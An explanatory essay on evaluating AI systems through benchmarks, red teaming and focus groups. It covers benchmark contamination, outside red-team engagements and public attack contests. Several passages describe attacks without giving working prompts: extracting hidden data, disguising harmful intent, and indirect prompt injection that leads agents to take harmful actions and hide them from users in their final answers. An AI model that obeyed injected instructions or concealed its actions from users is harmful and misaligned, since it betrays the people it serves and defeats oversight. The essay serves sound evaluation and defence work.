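# Ethical hacking and focus groups in the evaluation of AI systems

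## Benchmarks, authorised attacks and group discussions as tests of AI systems

Developers, researchers and regulators mostly compare AI systems using automated benchmarks. An automated benchmark is a fixed set of test items that an evaluator gives to an AI system and a program scores. Each item usually pairs an input, such as an exam question, with the output its writer wanted. A scoring rule turns the system's answers into a single number, often the percentage correct. People write the items and the scoring rule in advance, so nobody needs to step in once the test starts. The word "benchmark" comes from land surveying, where a bench mark was a horizontal groove that gave surveyors a fixed point for measuring heights.

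Two other methods, ethical hacking and focus groups, depend on people during the test itself. Ethical hacking means attacking a system with its owner's permission, within agreed limits, in order to report its weaknesses. When applied to AI, it is usually called red teaming and covers harmful outputs as well as security flaws. A red teamer may try to extract private data from a chatbot or get it to give medical advice that its owner has forbidden. Some red teamers work for the developer, while external testers are people or organisations outside it. A focus group is a moderated discussion among a few people chosen for a shared trait or experience. In tests of AI, participants try a system or read its answers, then discuss what it did.

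Writers disagree on where red teaming belongs in AI evaluation. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), treat it as a "qualitative" benchmark because people take part as judges or interrogators. NAAIMES (2026) excludes red-team testing, even when automated, from its guidance for evaluators, which appears on the website of Singapore's AI Safety Institute. Microsoft's red team, in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), describes red teaming as a way to go beyond safety benchmarks on a bare model by imitating real attacks on the whole product. This looseness causes problems. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed industry cases and the research literature, and argued that offering red teaming, as public documents define it, as a remedy for every risk comes close to "security theater".

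### Where the two methods come from

Red teams began in Cold War simulations that the RAND Corporation, a think tank, ran for the US military in the early 1960s. A red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team played the United States. Computer security specialists later used the name for groups that try to break into an organisation at its own request. These groups follow written rules of engagement, which list the systems that are off limits, and report back so that the organisation can improve its defences.

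The focus group goes back to research on propaganda during the Second World War. The sociologist Robert K. Merton had listeners in a radio studio press a red button when they disliked something and a green one when they liked it, then interviewed them about their reactions. He also worked on studies of army morale and training films in which researchers interviewed service personnel in groups. Merton and his co-author Patricia Kendall called the resulting procedure the focused interview. They meant it for people who had all experienced a situation that the investigator had already analysed. Two of its purposes apply directly to AI: finding where the actual effects differed from the anticipated ones, and finding subgroups that responded differently from everyone else.

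### One chatbot, three tests

A hypothetical supermarket chatbot that plans a week's meals shows what each method yields. The supermarket has set guardrails, which are rules on what the chatbot may and may not output. The chatbot must not use an ingredient that the customer has named as an allergen or propose a plan below a minimum daily energy intake. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run a pilot on a real system of this kind.

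For the benchmark, an evaluator writes 500 requests, each with a customer profile and a list of ingredients that must not appear. A program sends the requests to the planner and checks the ingredient lists it returns. Of the 500 plans, 480 contain no forbidden ingredients, so the score is 96%. A rival planner scores 93% on the same requests. The supermarket can rerun the benchmark overnight after every update.

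An external tester starts instead from a threat model, a statement of who might attack or misuse the system, for what purpose and with what means. Here the threat is a customer who wants a starvation diet and will argue for one. The tester holds thirty conversations over an afternoon. In one, at the nineteenth exchange, the chatbot produces a week's menu far below the permitted minimum. She reports this as a finding, which is a single recorded observation of a failure or harm together with the evidence for it. Her finding includes the full conversation, the version of the chatbot, the rule it broke and a note on who could come to harm.

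For the focus group, a moderator brings together eight people with type 1 diabetes who mostly cook South Asian food at home. One plan they are given puts nearly all the day's carbohydrate into the evening meal. It contains no allergen, and the benchmark's program would pass it. A woman who takes fixed doses of insulin explains that on this plan her blood sugar could fall dangerously low by mid-afternoon. Another answer tells the user to swap rice and dal for "proper healthy food". Five of the eight find this insulting, two are indifferent, and one thinks the advice is sound but the wording rude. The evaluator gets a transcript of the participants' reasons, including those they disagreed on.

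The 96% is still correct, as a statement about allergens.

### What benchmarks do well

Most people give low cost as their reason for using benchmarks. Eriksson and colleagues note that developers can run a benchmark repeatedly while building a model and get a signal each time. Older language tests ran on a laptop within a few hours, but newer ones are more expensive. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that one run of HELM, Stanford's suite of language-model tests, on 30 models in 2022 required $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and 20,000 hours on A100 processors for the open ones. Even an expensive benchmark, though, can be rerun without recruiting participants or using a moderator.

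I would be a mistake, though, to think of benchmarks only as the cheap option.

The greater strength of benchmarks is that they allow comparison. When two meal planners answer the same 500 requests under the same scoring rule, the gap between 96% and 93% comes from the planners and from chance, not from a tester's skill or mood. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) are mostly critical of benchmarks in *Reality Check*, but they credit them with pushing the field to large improvements. Regulators also rely on this comparability. Under the EU AI Act, they use benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk.

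Evaluators do not always take advantage of the fact that benchmarks can be rerun. Eriksson and colleagues cite a study of 24 prominent language-model benchmarks in which only four came with scripts for replicating the results, and no more than ten used repeated runs or reported statistical significance. Without repeated runs, readers cannot tell whether a three-point gap in scores would persist.

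### What benchmarks leave out

Two reviews give most of the evidence here, and they are good for different things. Eriksson and colleagues, who work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gathered about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 whose main subject was the shortcomings of benchmarks. They started from a well-known critique of 2021, then followed its references and the works that cited it. They sorted the complaints under nine heads:

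- poor collection and documentation of the data
- weak validity, where validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what its makers say it measures
- neglect of the social and cultural setting
- narrow scope
- commercial and competitive pressure
- gaming of the results
- reputations that rest on habits of citation
- saturation, when scores get so close to the maximum that a test no longer separates the models
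- risks that nobody foresaw

The reviewers looked for criticism and left out papers that only introduce or apply a benchmark, so their work shows that these defects occur but cannot be used to estimate what share of benchmarks have them.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) is the better source for percentages. The researchers coded 210 safety benchmarks by hand, and they describe their exact counts as indicative. Their percentages also give a rarely used benchmark the same weight as a famous one.

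By their count, 170 of the 210 (81%) test only for risks and triggers that their makers had defined beforehand. Another 33 search for new instances of a familiar risk, five test for failures already documented in other branches of machine-learning research, and two look for behaviour that nobody had predicted. Eriksson and colleagues describe a weakness that existing safety benchmarks had missed. In 2023, researchers found that one very simple instruction made ChatGPT output several megabytes of its training data. A test item for this would have been easy to write once somebody knew about it. The supermarket's 500 requests likewise contain nothing about the timing of meals, because their writer was thinking about allergens.

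Long conversations are also rare in the benchmarks. In 143 of the 210 (68%), the evaluator sends single messages and scores each reply in isolation. Such a test could easily have missed the starvation menu, which came at the nineteenth exchange. Benchmarks can have several turns, and some do. Yu and colleagues built a small one themselves, on teenagers' mental health, in which a second model writes part of the conversation. But someone still has to decide beforehand what kind of user to simulate.

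The setting in which people use a system gets even less attention. Weidinger and colleagues cite a count of generative AI evaluations up to December 2023, in which fewer than 6% considered how people and the system interact and fewer than 10% considered any wider context. These shares may have risen since. In medicine, one study in the review by Eriksson and colleagues compared the available clinical benchmarks with the tasks clinicians wanted AI to help with. Most of the benchmarks did not meet the clinicians' needs, and none covered the tasks they requested most urgently. Schwartz and colleagues argue more broadly that a benchmark covers a system's immediate output, whereas much of the benefit or harm depends on what people then do with it.

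Raters also often disagree about what is harmful. Someone has to decide which answers are acceptable before a program can score them, and 166 of the 210 benchmarks (79%) reduce the results to a pass/fail rate. When demographic groups differ systematically about the same scenario, Yu and colleagues argue, "this disagreement is signal, not noise", since it reveals whose values the scoring rule reflects. Using a language model as the judge, which decides whether an output counts as a failure, does not remove the difficulty. In Yu and colleagues' demonstration, the automated judge agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of 30 sampled answers. Most of its errors came where the expert saw a meaning beyond the explicit wording. In the supermarket's case, such a judge would have to reduce the reactions of five insulted people, two indifferent ones and one in between to a single label.

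### Leaked items and faulty items

Existing test items can also be misleading. Eriksson and colleagues describe an X-ray classifier that detected collapsed lungs with high accuracy. Most of the positive images showed a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition, and the model had learned to detect the tube. When researchers removed those images, its performance fell by over 20%.

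Benchmark results also become less reliable when test questions leak into a model's training data. Language models learn from text that developers collect across the internet, which may include the test. In 2023 two researchers gave GPT-4 problems from Codeforces, a site for coding competitions. The model regularly solved easy problems that the site had added before 5 September 2021, but none of those added later. Developers rarely report such overlap. An October 2024 study found that only nine of 30 models came with any statement about it.

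OpenAI measured both problems in two audits of coding benchmarks in 2026. In the original SWE-bench, from 2023, a model is given real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects and must repair the code so that it passes tests the model cannot see. Many items were unfair, so OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 items, and in August 2024 it published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Scores on this version became standard in announcements of new models. Eighteen months later progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test.

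The audit covered the 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers examined each. The auditors found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 cases, the tests required an implementation detail that was missing from the problem description, such as a particular function name. In 26, they checked for features that the description had left out, and the other seven had assorted faults. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the full set of 500, which is a minimum because the audit did not cover the other 362. If no model could fairly solve any of the 82, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, barely above the best score at the time.

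Models did not always solve the benchmark problems fairly. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem over 15 turns. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original human fix or details from the problem statement word for word. OpenAI described this set-up as automated red teaming, so the evidence that the benchmark had leaked came from something close to an attack.

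OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The pass rate of the leading models on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer study. AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the full set. Human engineers, five to a task, found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. Some of the faulty tests reject correct work, which lowers the score, while others check so little that incomplete work passes, which raises it. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong about one person's separate audit, estimates that 15 to 24% of tasks are unsolvable. "Unsolvable" is a narrower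 category than "broken", so the two results need not conflict.

SWE-Bench Pro appears to have a larger share of flawed problems than the other benchmark, at about 30% of the whole set compared with at least 16.4%. The 59.4% figure for the other benchmark is a share of only the problems that auditors checked, so it is not directly comparable with the 30%. Even the whole-set comparison is uncertain, because the auditors chose problems that a model had failed, while a filter screened all of SWE-Bench Pro.

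Keeping test data secret helps against leaks. In July 2026 NIST announced an evaluation programme that withholds its test data from developers, according to PYMNTS in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Better practices would help with faulty test items, but NIST says in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance, that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge". Neither measure addresses harms that no test item covers.

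### Finding a failure and estimating how often it occurs

Schwartz and colleagues would use red teaming to identify failures and field testing to determine how widespread those failures are. In field testing, people use a system as they ordinarily would.

One method is rarely good at both finding rare failures and estimating how often they occur. Suppose the meal planner produces a starvation menu in one of every 10,000 ordinary conversations. An evaluator who draws 500 conversations at random has a probability of 1 − 0.9999^500, or just under 5%, of seeing at least one such menu. Yet if customers hold a million conversations a month, about a hundred of them end with one. The external tester found one in an afternoon because she designed her thirty attempts to produce it, so her one success can't be used to estimate the rate in ordinary conversations. Even if all thirty attempts had failed,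 a more skilled tester might have succeeded the next day.

The same is largely true of the focus group. Five of the eight participants found an answer insulting, but the moderator had chosen all eight for their personal characteristics, and they heard one another before they spoke. Their reasons are good evidence that the answer can insult people and of why it does, but the count doesn't support a claim that 62.5% of customers would find it insulting.

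A benchmark score is an estimate, but of something narrow: how the system does on items like those in the set. To get from there to what customers meet, an evaluator also needs to know how often people make such requests. Yu and colleagues work this through for an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, by multiplying the share of harmful requests that it did not refuse by the share of such requests in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations:

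exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of such requests in real use

For self-harm, the model refused 97.8% of the benchmark's requests. Such requests make up 0.05% of real ones, so roughly one real request in 90,000 would be about self-harm and not be refused. For hate and toxicity, the refusal rate was 95.1% and the share 0.14%, or roughly one in 15,000. Unrefused requests are therefore about six times as frequent for hate and toxicity as for self-harm, although the refusal rates are similar. Two other rows in the same table do not follow from the formula, so the method deserves more trust than the figures. The calculation also assumes that the benchmark's requests resemble real ones. Yu and colleagues therefore want evaluators to write "observed frequency" where many now write "probability".

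Discovery is not the weaker task. If the supermarket wants to know whether its planner needs repair, one conversation in which the planner produces a starvation menu is enough. To choose between two planners, it needs failure rates, and Weidinger and colleagues say bluntly that red teaming and case-by-case audits still fall far short of systematic assessment. Red teams do often publish an attack success rate, the percentage of attack goals that a judge counts as achieved. Whether that rate estimates anything beyond the exercise itself depends on how the testers chose their goals and counted their attempts.

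## Outside experts who attack a system before release

A developer that invites outsiders to attack its system determines much of the result in advance by choosing the testers, the version they test and the risks they look for. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI makes these choices. The company has used outside testers for its major releases since the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. The account is OpenAI's own, so the company chose which successes to report, but it is fairly open about the method's limits.

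OpenAI gives four reasons for using outside testers. They find risks nobody at the company had thought of, and they look for ways around its safeguards. They bring knowledge of fields such as law, medicine and regional politics. Their independence is supposed to reduce conflicts of interest, although OpenAI still picks them.

### Planning an engagement

OpenAI's planners begin with a threat model. For each area, they try to answer "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?", using early test results, past trouble with the company's content policies and the uses they expect. For medicine, they ask whether the model has become over-confident and whether it invents citations more often. Internal teams usually set the first priorities because they have seen the early results, and outside testers can then narrow or widen the list.

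Developers choose whom to invite partly based on the threat model. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to expertise in the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the risk of a model acting autonomously or seeking power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it gave more weight to experience with misleading pictures and bias in images. The company also considers testers' languages, location, age and gender. Outside testers may be individual specialists, academic groups or firms that sell red teaming. Some developers also invite the public to test their systems in prize contests.

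What testers find depends heavily on the version they attack. Ahmad and colleagues compare four levels of access:

| Version the testers get | What they can learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Early model without safeguards | What the underlying model can do | Hard to use, and unlike the eventual product |
| Early model with some safeguards | Whether the model refuses as its developers intended | The released product will behave differently |
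| Pre-release model with safeguards in the model and the surrounding system | Whether some of the system's defences hold | May lack the monitoring and enforcement of the released product |
| Released product | How the full set of defences holds up, including around connected tools | Users already have it |

Giving outside experts early access leaves time to fix what they find, but a safeguard added a month later can make their findings obsolete, and a half-trained model may answer too poorly to show what the finished one could do. Testing the released product avoids both problems, but by then users can already run into the faults. A report of a successful attack is therefore of little use unless it names the version tested.

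OpenAI's written instructions for testers serve some of the same purposes as rules of engagement in computer security. They may describe the model and its known limits, the existing safeguards, the interface, the priority risks and how to record results. Testers in an exploratory campaign can often try whatever they like, while a more structured campaign may assign them domains and threat models. The account is much more specific about where testers should look than about what is off limits. Once a model can browse, run code or call other systems, restrictions on testers deserve as much care as targets, since an attack on the model may have effects outside it.

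Feffer and Sinha found a trade-off in how testers were instructed in the industry cases they studied. Detailed instructions steer testers towards problems the developer already suspects, while loose ones can produce findings with little relevance to real use. Loose instructions don't guarantee variety either. In one case, testers with limited time kept returning to the same kind of harm because the model produced it easily.

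### From the sessions to the fixes

The interface also affects what testers find. Programmatic access lets them send many inputs automatically, while the consumer product shows them roughly what a customer would see. OpenAI has also used specialised platforms where testers can compare several outputs side by side and answer set questions about them. The time available varies widely. In two of Feffer and Sinha's cases, red teaming continued for six or seven months before release, while crowdworkers elsewhere spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task.

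Testers document their findings, usually in a set format that includes the conversation, the type of harm and a severity rating. OpenAI's staff then decide which findings are failures. They check whether an existing policy covers the example and whether the output breaks it. If no policy applies, they decide whether to write one or change what they want the model to do. Testers may have expected a different answer. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge such disagreements but don't explain how the company settles them.

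Some findings are straightforward to fix. Testers of a DALL-E system found a class of indirect descriptions that got past its defences against sexually explicit images, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before release.

Testers of GPT-4o's speech mode found that the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's own voice. Scoring the answers only for accuracy would have missed this, but a person talking to the model could hear that something was wrong. Voice imitation can help fraudsters, but here the model did it unprompted, and OpenAI treated it partly as a user experience problem, since the assistant was supposed to keep to its preset voices. The company added safeguards and built an automated evaluation that detects departures from those voices.

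### Amazon's outside firms

Amazon divided the work among several organisations. Amazon (2025) explains in its technical report on the Nova models that benchmarks with fixed items mostly test requests whose harmful purpose is obvious, and that it uses red teaming to test attempts to disguise that purpose.

According to the report, ActiveFence, an outside firm with over 150 specialists in AI safety and content moderation, produced more than 9,700 adversarial prompts in 20 categories. Some were meant to draw harmful content out of the model, and others to manipulate it or extract sensitive information. In a separate exercise, Amazon's own analysts and specialists developed over 300 attack techniques.

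Three other organisations tested for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A team at Deloitte asked the model 30 biology questions and graded the answers for scientific accuracy and for usefulness to someone seeking to do harm. It then asked follow-up questions wherever the first answer looked worrying. Nemesys Insights brought together eight specialists for a six-hour planning exercise, with two teams and two scenarios about illicit radiological or nuclear material. The Gomes Group at Carnegie Mellon University combined manual and automated tests, including 1,810 prompts about the hazard labels of 362 common chemicals.

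These methods are more varied than Amazon's explanation suggests. Asking a model to classify common chemicals doesn't involve disguising anyone's intent, and Deloitte's opening questions amount to a small benchmark with human judges. Deloitte's work goes beyond a benchmark because the testers could ask follow-up questions about answers they hadn't foreseen.

Amazon says it changed the models during development in response to the outside testers' feedback. It also has a language model write variations of prompts that people have identified as likely to cause a violation, and keeps the successful ones for the next round. But its account of the outside testing doesn't include how many of ActiveFence's prompts worked, or in which categories. Without those results, the average of 485 prompts per category indicates only how much effort went into the testing, and readers can't judge how well the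 model resisted the attacks.

### What practitioners say about the work

*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) describes a messier process than company reports do. It draws on interviews with 17 people in China who did red teaming on generative AI or worked closely with it. The interviewees' average age was 26, and more than half had under a year's experience. Two worked for firms that test other companies' systems, and one was an outside expert on a government project. Most of the others worked inside technology companies or did research at universities. The researchers recruited partly through the interviewees' own contacts, so the study can't show how common the problems it describes are.

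The interviewees disagreed about what the job was. The two from testing firms saw themselves as stand-ins for hackers, looking for security flaws. Others compared the work to content moderation done in advance. When the researchers asked whom they were protecting, their answers included teenagers, people who easily believe false information, and the customers of one shopping platform.

Eleven described testing that started only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. By then, a serious finding threatens the launch. One tester from an outside firm recalled that by the fifth day his boss was hinting that they should let the defenders win. Another tester's team found that they could reach the back end of weather-prediction software and pause the sensors linked to the AI system. Managers at first liked the team's invented disaster reports and thought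 the reports might work as promotion on social media, but later they were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. The defenders could not fix the weakness because it lay in the system's architecture.

The two sides are also often unequal. In one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

Some organisations tested only for a list of forbidden words. The outside expert on the government project received between four and five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether a chatbot would repeat them. A tester at a social media company said that his team didn't discuss anything beyond its assigned keywords. A benchmark could have done most of this work, and both testers could miss harms that used none of the listed words. An employee of a shopping platform gave a commercial reason for testing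 so narrowly. Her company aimed to be "the second least compliant" because regulators were unlikely to single out one company among many offenders.

One researcher in these interviews said that testers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for faults along the same lines, which makes them less creative. That is a reason to use outsiders, but hiring a separate firm doesn't remove the pressure to go easy on a system, since the two testers with the most detailed stories of interference both worked for such firms.

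Experts can also be poor substitutes for users. Psychologists advising on a psychological therapy system saw no problem with the standard assessment questionnaires. But when an AI system delivered the questionnaires, users often found them confusing or unsatisfactory, and many had no patience for their full length.

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or reuse collections of adversarial prompts. Fifteen were PhD students, only three came from industry, and all had a background in computer science. Twenty saw red teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible inputs, where success meant finding many varied failures. The other two saw it as detecting inappropriate content, using labels that define in advance what is harmful.

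These different ideas lead to different tests, but most of the group shared some habits. Nineteen of the 22 concentrated on single messages, a limitation Yu and colleagues also found in most safety benchmarks. People who reused a dataset usually adopted its definition of harm and rarely questioned it. One exception was a participant who removed 100 copyright prompts from a well-known dataset because he disagreed with the labels. Another participant couldn't decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law in his home country differed from that where he was working. None of the participants reported working with anyone outside computer science on red teaming.

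Most of these people were academics, so the study is better evidence about the material testers inherit than about paid engagements. It does suggest why attacking a system by hand can miss the same problems a benchmark misses: when attackers start from somebody else's list of harms, what they find still depends a good deal on that list.

### Microsoft's alliance with universities

In July 2026 Microsoft announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA), a programme led by the company's own AI red team, in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026). The programme is meant to bring in outside knowledge because, Microsoft argues, many of the most dangerous failures require specialist, multilingual or regional knowledge that no single internal team can fully reproduce.

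The first part of EXTRA consists of gifts to 18 university labs on six continents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats*. Pistorius (2026) reports in *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* that the University of Washington received $25,000, and NYU (2026) announced a gift of the same size. If all 18 labs received that amount, the total would be $450,000.

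The gifts are unrestricted research funding, and Microsoft says it doesn't want to steer the research towards particular products or results. This protects the researchers' independence better than a contract would, but it also means that a lab can take the money and never test a Microsoft system. So a lab's membership of EXTRA is no evidence that outsiders have examined any particular model before its release.

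### What the work costs

Expert testing takes a lot of time and money, and Ahmad and colleagues think that poorer organisations may be unable to do it at scale. The cost is hard to estimate because none of Feffer and Sinha's cases came with a full account of it. Turning findings into automated tests spreads the expense over later versions, but people still have to find the problems first.

The work can also harm testers' mental health, because they have to think like attackers and spend hours with harmful material. OpenAI's account recommends fair pay, informed consent and mental-health support. Ren and colleagues found that most of the companies in their study offered no formal psychological help, so workers relied on one another or kept quiet. In one red team, managers gradually moved the review of AI-generated pornography from men to women, whom they considered less likely to quit.

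If testers find a way round a safeguard, attackers could use it until the developer fixes the weakness, so developers need to control who learns of it. Outside testers can also have conflicts of interest. Early access gives them an advantage over rivals if they have research or business interests in the same area, and those who hope to be invited back may have reasons to stay on good terms with the developer.

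Automation could take over some of the routine and unpleasant work. In Ren and colleagues' main round of interviews, 11 of 15 testers had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the ones available. Some called those tools inaccurate or ill-suited to their needs, though the tools may well have improved since. Meanwhile, the human part of the job gets harder as models improve, because testers need more expertise to tell whether a sophisticated answer is dangerous.

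### The "security theater" objection

Feffer and Sinha accept that companies may do effective work behind closed doors. They warned of "security theater" because the public definitions of red teaming leave open who should do the work, what they should look for, what resources they need and what should happen afterwards. A regulator who requires "red teaming" under such a definition could get six months of expert work or an afternoon of it.

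A review examined 104 research papers and six exercises in attacking AI models, all from 2023 or earlier. All six exercises found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. Specific examples were made public from only three exercises, including one whose full set of 38,961 attacks was released. Outsiders often couldn't tell whether the developer had dealt adequately with the problems. Of the research papers, 69 dealt only with risks whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, while 19 dealt only with harms the reviewers considered unacceptable in any context, such as leaks of private data.

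The absence of a blocked release is weaker evidence than it first appears, because a developer that repairs a fault and then releases the model has used the exercise properly. Six publicly reported cases also can't show what developers generally do. In all six, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the exercises were only for show.

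The complaint about disclosure is harder to answer. Unless a developer says what it fixed, outsiders cannot tell whether it repaired a problem or decided to leave it. Authority is also a problem. Feffer and Sinha point out that internal teams may never recommend stopping a release because they have conflicts of interest, while external teams may recommend it but often lack the power to enforce it.

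Their remedy is a list of questions for planners to answer before, during and after the exercise. The questions include which version the testers will attack, what level of risk is acceptable, which methods testers may use and whether their resources match a real attacker's. After the exercise, planners state who is responsible for each fix and how anyone will know that it works. The answers would make two exercises easier to compare, even if they used different methods.

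Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that developers concentrate on attacking the model and neglect the people, software and institutions around it. They would keep those attacks but add a team from several professions, including policy experts and ethicists, to question the whole project at seven stages, from before design begins, when the team asks whether the problem needs AI at all, to the system's retirement. They say red teaming is merely "performative" unless somebody at every stage tracks the findings, ranks them, acts on them and checks that the remedy hasn't caused a new problem.

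Starting earlier, which Ren and colleagues also recommend along with research on real users, would relieve some of the pressure they describe, because an architectural flaw is easier to fix before developers have built everything else on top of it. But a term that covers everything from a system's first idea to its retirement is even vaguer than the one Feffer and Sinha complained about. The demand for follow-up is the more useful half of the proposal, since a developer could publish a list of findings with the action it took on each, and outsiders could check the list.

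In OpenAI's own account, Ahmad and colleagues concede part of the objection. They write that red teaming needs "externally specified thresholds" and a way to hold somebody accountable for the risks it uncovers, but they don't propose any thresholds.

### What a case report can support

One recording of GPT-4o speaking in a user's voice proves that the tested version could do it but, like the meal planner's starvation menu, doesn't show how often the fault occurs in ordinary use. The finding also applies only to the version tested, since an update may remove the fault or bring it back.

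An exercise that finds nothing is harder to interpret than one that finds problems, partly because the testers may never have tried the relevant area. Feffer and Sinha therefore want developers to name the significant risks their testers knowingly left out. A useful report would also give the number of testers, their expertise, the hours they spent on each area and their access to the system.

Testing by government institutes may make some of these reports easier to compare. In May 2026 Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to give the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute models to test before release, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. The institutes have access to national-security expertise that Microsoft says it needs for this kind of test. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center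 for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) also describes joint work with NIST on "more systematic and reproducible" methods for adversarial testing, including shared datasets and workflows. If a second team could repeat the first team's attacks on the same version, evaluators could at least tell how much of a clean result was due to the system and how much to the testers.

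## Public contests, open exercises and bug bounties

A public contest lets anyone who meets the entry rules attack an AI system, not just experts hired by the developer. Hundreds or thousands of people may attack the same models over a few days or weeks. The organisers set the targets, such as getting a shopping agent to buy something it should refuse, and reward successes with points or money. A bug bounty is also open to outsiders, but it pays them for reporting flaws, and they often choose what to look for.

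Opening a test to the public adds a great many attempts. The largest contest described below had about 1.8 million, across 22 models and 44 scenarios. If attempts were independent, that many would have a 95% probability of revealing a weakness that worked only once in 600,000 tries. But if they were spread evenly, each combination of model and scenario would get only about 1,860 attempts, enough to find a one-in-620 weakness with the same probability. People learn from their failures, so a determined attacker may do better than this calculation suggests.

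The organisers give up some control in return. They know much less about what each participant looked for, and how hard they worked, than they would with a contracted team.

### The 2023 exercise at DEF CON

SeedAI, AI Village and Humane Intelligence organised the first large public exercise, held in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. The Business Wire press release *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI.

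The organisers published their first figures in a set of slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with the models. They could choose from 21 tasks, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, make an arithmetic mistake or invent a landmark. Participants submitted 6,384 conversations in which they thought they had succeeded, and graders accepted 2,702 of them (42.3%). The slides give the acceptance rate as 45.39% without explaining the difference.

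Some tasks attracted far more attention than others. The credit card task drew 2,350 conversations, about twelve times as many as the 191 for "overcorrection", in which participants had to show that a model treated a minority group inconsistently with the majority. A participant can see at once whether a model has revealed a secret number, but has to compare several answers to show inconsistent treatment. This helps explain the gap, which doesn't measure the relative importance of the two problems.

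ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* reports success rates of 76% for attempts to elicit faulty maths, 61% for geographic misinformation and 45% for legal misinformation. It concludes that chatbots were hard to trick into breaking their own rules but easy to lead into inaccuracies. But the percentages cover only what participants chose to submit. They had no reason to submit correct answers, so the 76% isn't the models' overall error rate in maths.

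### Gray Swan's contests against AI agents

Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, has run the Arena, an online platform for such contests, since September 2024. Its early contests were mostly about chatbots. In 2025 it turned to AI agents, systems that use a language model to take actions through tools such as email or a payment service.

The company ran its first large agent contest with the UK AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which over 62,000 succeeded. They attacked 22 anonymised models in 44 simulated scenarios. In one, the agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and participants had to get it to disclose somebody else's records. In another, they had to get a sales agent to charge at least $350 for a vial of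 insulin when the legal maximum was $35. Every model failed repeatedly on every targeted kind of behaviour.

An automated judge gave the first verdict on each entry, and participants could appeal to experts at the institute. The prizes came to $171,800.

Attacks succeeded in 12.7% of sessions overall. The rate was 5.7% when participants talked to the agent directly and 27.1% when they used indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent will read while working, such as a web page or a log file.

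A second contest, in late 2025, used only indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios for a share of $40,000. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user a final answer that concealed it. A program checked the action, and a second judge scored the answer against written criteria. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

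The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped to analyse the data. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues for contests on the grounds that real attackers keep adapting to their targets, unlike a fixed set of known attacks.

On 20 October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with a contest offering $300,000 in prizes, its largest so far. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) names Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI as sponsors. The contest again concerns indirect injection, with new scenarios each week until 2 November. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the targets as "production agent harnesses", the software that connects a model to its tools in real products. Attacks on these should reveal more about the risks customers face than attacks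 on a model alone would.

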